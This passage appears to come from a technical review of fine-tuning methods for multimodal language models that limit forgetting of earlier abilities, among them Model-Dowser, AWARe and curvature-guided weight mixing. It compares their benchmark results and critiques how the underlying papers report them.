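Merging can also do better than the table suggests. Full fine-tuning on IconQA had probably left NVILA answering in the wrong format. Model Tailor raised its GQA score from 0.0 to 53.0 and kept its IconQA score at 95.0. Discarding most of the weight changes removed much of this apparent format problem but preserved the ability to do IconQA, so the two did not depend on the same changes. SPIDER reached only 23.7 on GQA in the same test.

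How much a mask helps depends on the learning rate. On ImageNet-R, at a rate of 10⁻⁴, LLaVA's held-out score was 5.1 with full fine-tuning, 11.0 with SPIDER and 46.8 with Model-Dowser. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the scores were 52.5, 57.3 and 59.9.

### When training reaches the early layers

The three merging methods collapsed once training went beyond the last 16 layers, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to disruption that merging cannot undo. DARE's design is enough to explain its collapse, because the method reproduces the fine-tuned model, including any disruption.

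SPIDER stayed stable over more layers, but it needed too much memory to run on LLaVA beyond 20 layers, even on processors with 143 gigabytes each. The paper's passage comparing the methods at "all 32 layers" therefore cannot describe a completed SPIDER run on LLaVA.

Model-Dowser's held-out scores barely changed as training spread to the whole decoder, whereas full fine-tuning took LLaVA's score on COCO from 57.3 to 4.5:

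| Model and task | Model-Dowser: last 20 layers | Model-Dowser: all layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 59.1 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA, ImageNet-R | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| NVILA, COCO | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| NVILA, ImageNet-R | 58.8 | 56.6 |

### How much the choice matters

Model-Dowser differs from full fine-tuning in two ways. It changes few weights, and it chooses them by score. To separate these, Hwang and colleagues trained the same number of weights chosen at random. The held-out scores below are for ImageNet-R with every decoder layer open to training:

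| Share of weights updated | LLaVA, random | LLaVA, scored | NVILA, random | NVILA, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.6 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| 25% | 43.3 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| 50% | 20.4 | 27.9 | 39.2 | 47.5 |
| 75% | 12.0 | 13.6 | 25.6 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 24.9 |
| 100% | 9.4 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

When fine-tuning could change only 10% of LLaVA's weights, choosing them at random preserved 45.2 more points than full fine-tuning, and choosing them by score preserved 46.4 more. Almost all of the protection came from changing few weights. At 50%, choosing at random preserved 11.0 more points than full fine-tuning and choosing by score preserved 18.5 more, so the score accounted for two-fifths of the benefit.

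The pattern is the same on COCO. At 10%, the random and scored choices left LLaVA at 58.8 and 59.0, both with a caption score of 120.8. At 50%, they left it at 33.1 and 39.2. Hwang and colleagues call the difference at 50% statistically significant, but their p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For ImageNet-R, the p-value is 0.007.

The score therefore helps most when more weights are trained than these tasks require. LLaVA reached 88.5 on ImageNet-R when a random tenth of its weights were trained and 89.8 when all of them were. The score would help more on a task that needs more trainable weights.

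Hwang and colleagues attribute forgetting mainly to a failure to preserve the most sensitive weights. At low ratios, the results with random masks suggest a simpler cause, the total distance the weights move. If each trained weight moves equally far, training only a tenth of them reduces that distance by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A lower learning rate could have a similar effect. Full fine-tuning of LLaVA's last 20 layers at a quarter of the usual rate gave a held-out score of 52.5 and a target score of 89.5, close to the 54.6 and 88.5 from training a random tenth of the weights across all 32 layers. The two runs cover different numbers of layers, so the match is only suggestive.

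### Must the early layers stay fixed?

These results rule out the strongest version of the claim about early layers, that any change to them causes severe forgetting. Training a random tenth of the weights in every LLaVA layer, including the first, left a held-out score of 54.6, far above the 29.2 left by freezing the first 12 layers and training the other 20 in full. For someone fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, limiting how many weights change reduces forgetting much more than freezing the early layers does.

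A weaker claim could still be true, that early layers tolerate large changes less well than late ones. With Model-Dowser's mask, making the first 12 layers trainable lowered LLaVA's score by 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and 0.1 on COCO. With full fine-tuning, it lowered the scores by 19.8 and 52.8. Testing the claim would require applying random masks to only the first 12 layers in one run and only the last 12 in another, with the same number of trained weights in each.

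Restricting decoder training to late layers does not always prevent forgetting. Huang and colleagues trained only the projector and the last two decoder layers of LLaVA, at a decoder learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in Model-Dowser's main tests. The average score on four held-out benchmarks fell from 61.1 to 51.8 after fine-tuning on Flickr30k and to 48.8 after COCO. No early decoder layer changed, though the projector may have caused part of the loss.

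### Five tasks in a row

A mask might protect the original abilities and still let each new task damage the one before. Hwang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in sequence on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance, and compared Model-Dowser with Model Tailor and MoELoRA, which combines several LoRA modules:

| Method | Average just after each task | Average at the end | Backward transfer | Held-out score |
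|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 37.6 | – | 63.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.2 | 54.7 | −15.6 | 40.2 |
| Model Tailor | 69.1 | 55.9 | −13.2 | 40.6 |
| MoELoRA | 67.9 | 60.0 | −7.8 | 61.2 |
| Model-Dowser | 69.1 | 66.6 | −2.5 | 61.2 |

Model-Dowser learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning and retained almost all of it. Its held-out score ties with MoELoRA's and is 2.7 points below the original model's, although the paper's text describes it as better than both. The reported backward transfer figures are also smaller in magnitude than the paper's formula would give. They match an average over all five tasks, including the last, on which performance has had no time to decline. Averaging over the first four gives about −3.1 for Model-Dowser and −19.4 for full fine-tuning, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

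A mask may not be necessary for this result, since Li and colleagues' full fine-tuning at a low learning rate ended at 66.9 on the same five domains. The two methods could still differ in how well they preserve general abilities.

### AWARe: freezing the most active rows

*AWARe* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that attention is safer to train than the MLP. It trains only the projector and the query, key and value matrices, and freezes the MLPs and the attention output matrix. Within the trained matrices, it uses a mask to freeze the rows that produce the most active outputs.

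To find these rows, they run the original model on 200 examples from each of four old tasks. They measure each output's activity over the whole sequence, scale the results so that every example counts equally, and average them. They then rank the rows of all the trained matrices together and freeze the top 30%.

AWARe froze 30% of the rows in its chosen matrices while LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on IconQA. The model's average on the four old tasks fell from 61.1 to 60.1, and it scored 86.9 on IconQA. Freezing a random 30% of the rows instead lowered the old-task average to 49.9. Choosing the rows well therefore preserved about ten points, compared with one or two at Model-Dowser's usual ratio. The choice matters more for AWARe because the other 70% of the rows can still change, which puts more of the old-task performance at risk.

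Oddly, freezing only the most active 1% of rows in the ablation gave an average of 58.4, far better than freezing a random 30%. Either updating a very small number of rows causes most of the damage, or the random run differed in some other way. A run with no frozen rows would help to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison of freezing ratios starts at 1%.

When Liao and colleagues applied the same protection to the MLPs and trained them too, scores on the old tasks fell below 30. Model-Dowser trains MLP weights without a similar drop, but it changes only a tenth of them. It also failed to protect LLaVA on ImageNet-R when three-quarters of the weights were trainable.

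AWARe ranks rows across layers, so it can freeze more rows in some layers than in others. The frozen query and key rows were concentrated in early layers, while the frozen value rows were spread more evenly. AWARe scales each matrix's activity to the same total length, so a matrix can gain many frozen rows because its activity is evenly spread. The concentration in early layers therefore does not show that those layers are more active. Ranking across layers had only a small benefit. At a 30% ratio, the model kept 98.4% of its old performance, compared with 96.5% when every layer froze an equal share. At 10%, equal shares did slightly better.

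On COCO, AWARe averaged 57.6 on the old tasks and SPIDER averaged 54.5, but this comparison needs care. The SPIDER scores are identical to those that Huang and colleagues had published for training only the last two layers, so the two methods probably ran under very different settings.

AWARe limited learning of the new task more on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on driving questions raised accuracy from 21.3% to 56.0% but cut the document-reading score from 94.7 to 19.0. AWARe kept that score at 90.1 but raised driving accuracy only to 46.3%, a gain more than a quarter smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

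AWARe also needs calibration data. In the main test, this data came from the training sets of the same four benchmarks used to measure forgetting, which could have inflated the measured retention. Replacing it with questions from MMMU lowered retention only from 98.4% to 97.4%.

### Curvature-guided mixing

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, return to merging but score each weight for the old tasks as well as the new one. They treat each loss as a bowl around its own best value. If $h_0$ is the curvature of the old tasks' loss for a weight and $h_1$ that of the new task's loss, the merged value $\theta$ should minimise

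$$\tfrac{1}{2}h_1(\theta - \theta_1)^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}h_0(\theta - \theta_0)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of the old tasks. The solution moves the tuned weight back towards its original value by the fraction

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha h_0}{h_1 + \alpha h_0}$$

For example, let $\alpha = 0.1$, $h_0 = 30$ and $h_1 = 1$. Then $\lambda = 3/4$, and a weight that training moved from 0.20 to 0.24 ends at 0.21. A second version ranks weights by $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - \alpha h_0)(\theta_1 - \theta_0)^2$, fully restores those with the lowest scores and leaves the rest as trained. The restored weights matter more to the old tasks than to the new one and have moved far.

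Yang and colleagues estimate both curvatures from squared gradients, using eight examples from each old task. The calculation ignores interactions between weights and assumes that both models sit at the bottom of their bowls. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on OKVQA:

| Method | Average of eight old benchmarks | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.1 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.4 | 58.0 |
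| Model Tailor | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Curvature-guided, partial return | 64.2 | 59.8 |
| Curvature-guided, all or nothing | 65.7 | 60.2 |

The old-task curvature provided most of the benefit. The all-or-nothing version had an H-score of 62.8. Using the size of the change with only the old-task curvature gave 61.7, and using it with only the new-task curvature gave 53.1. This supports the objection that Model Tailor scores weights for the wrong purpose.

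In tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring a tenth of the trained weights was enough to recover nearly all the old abilities. By contrast, when Model-Dowser froze the most important tenth in advance and trained the other 90%, LLaVA kept a held-out score of only 10.2 on ImageNet-R. Part of the difference may be that an importance score computed after training can reflect how far each weight moved. Training depth may also matter, because Yang and colleagues trained only the projectors and the last 12 decoder layers of LLaVA or the last six of Qwen. Earlier merging methods also worked at such depths, and failed only when layers closer to the input were trained too.
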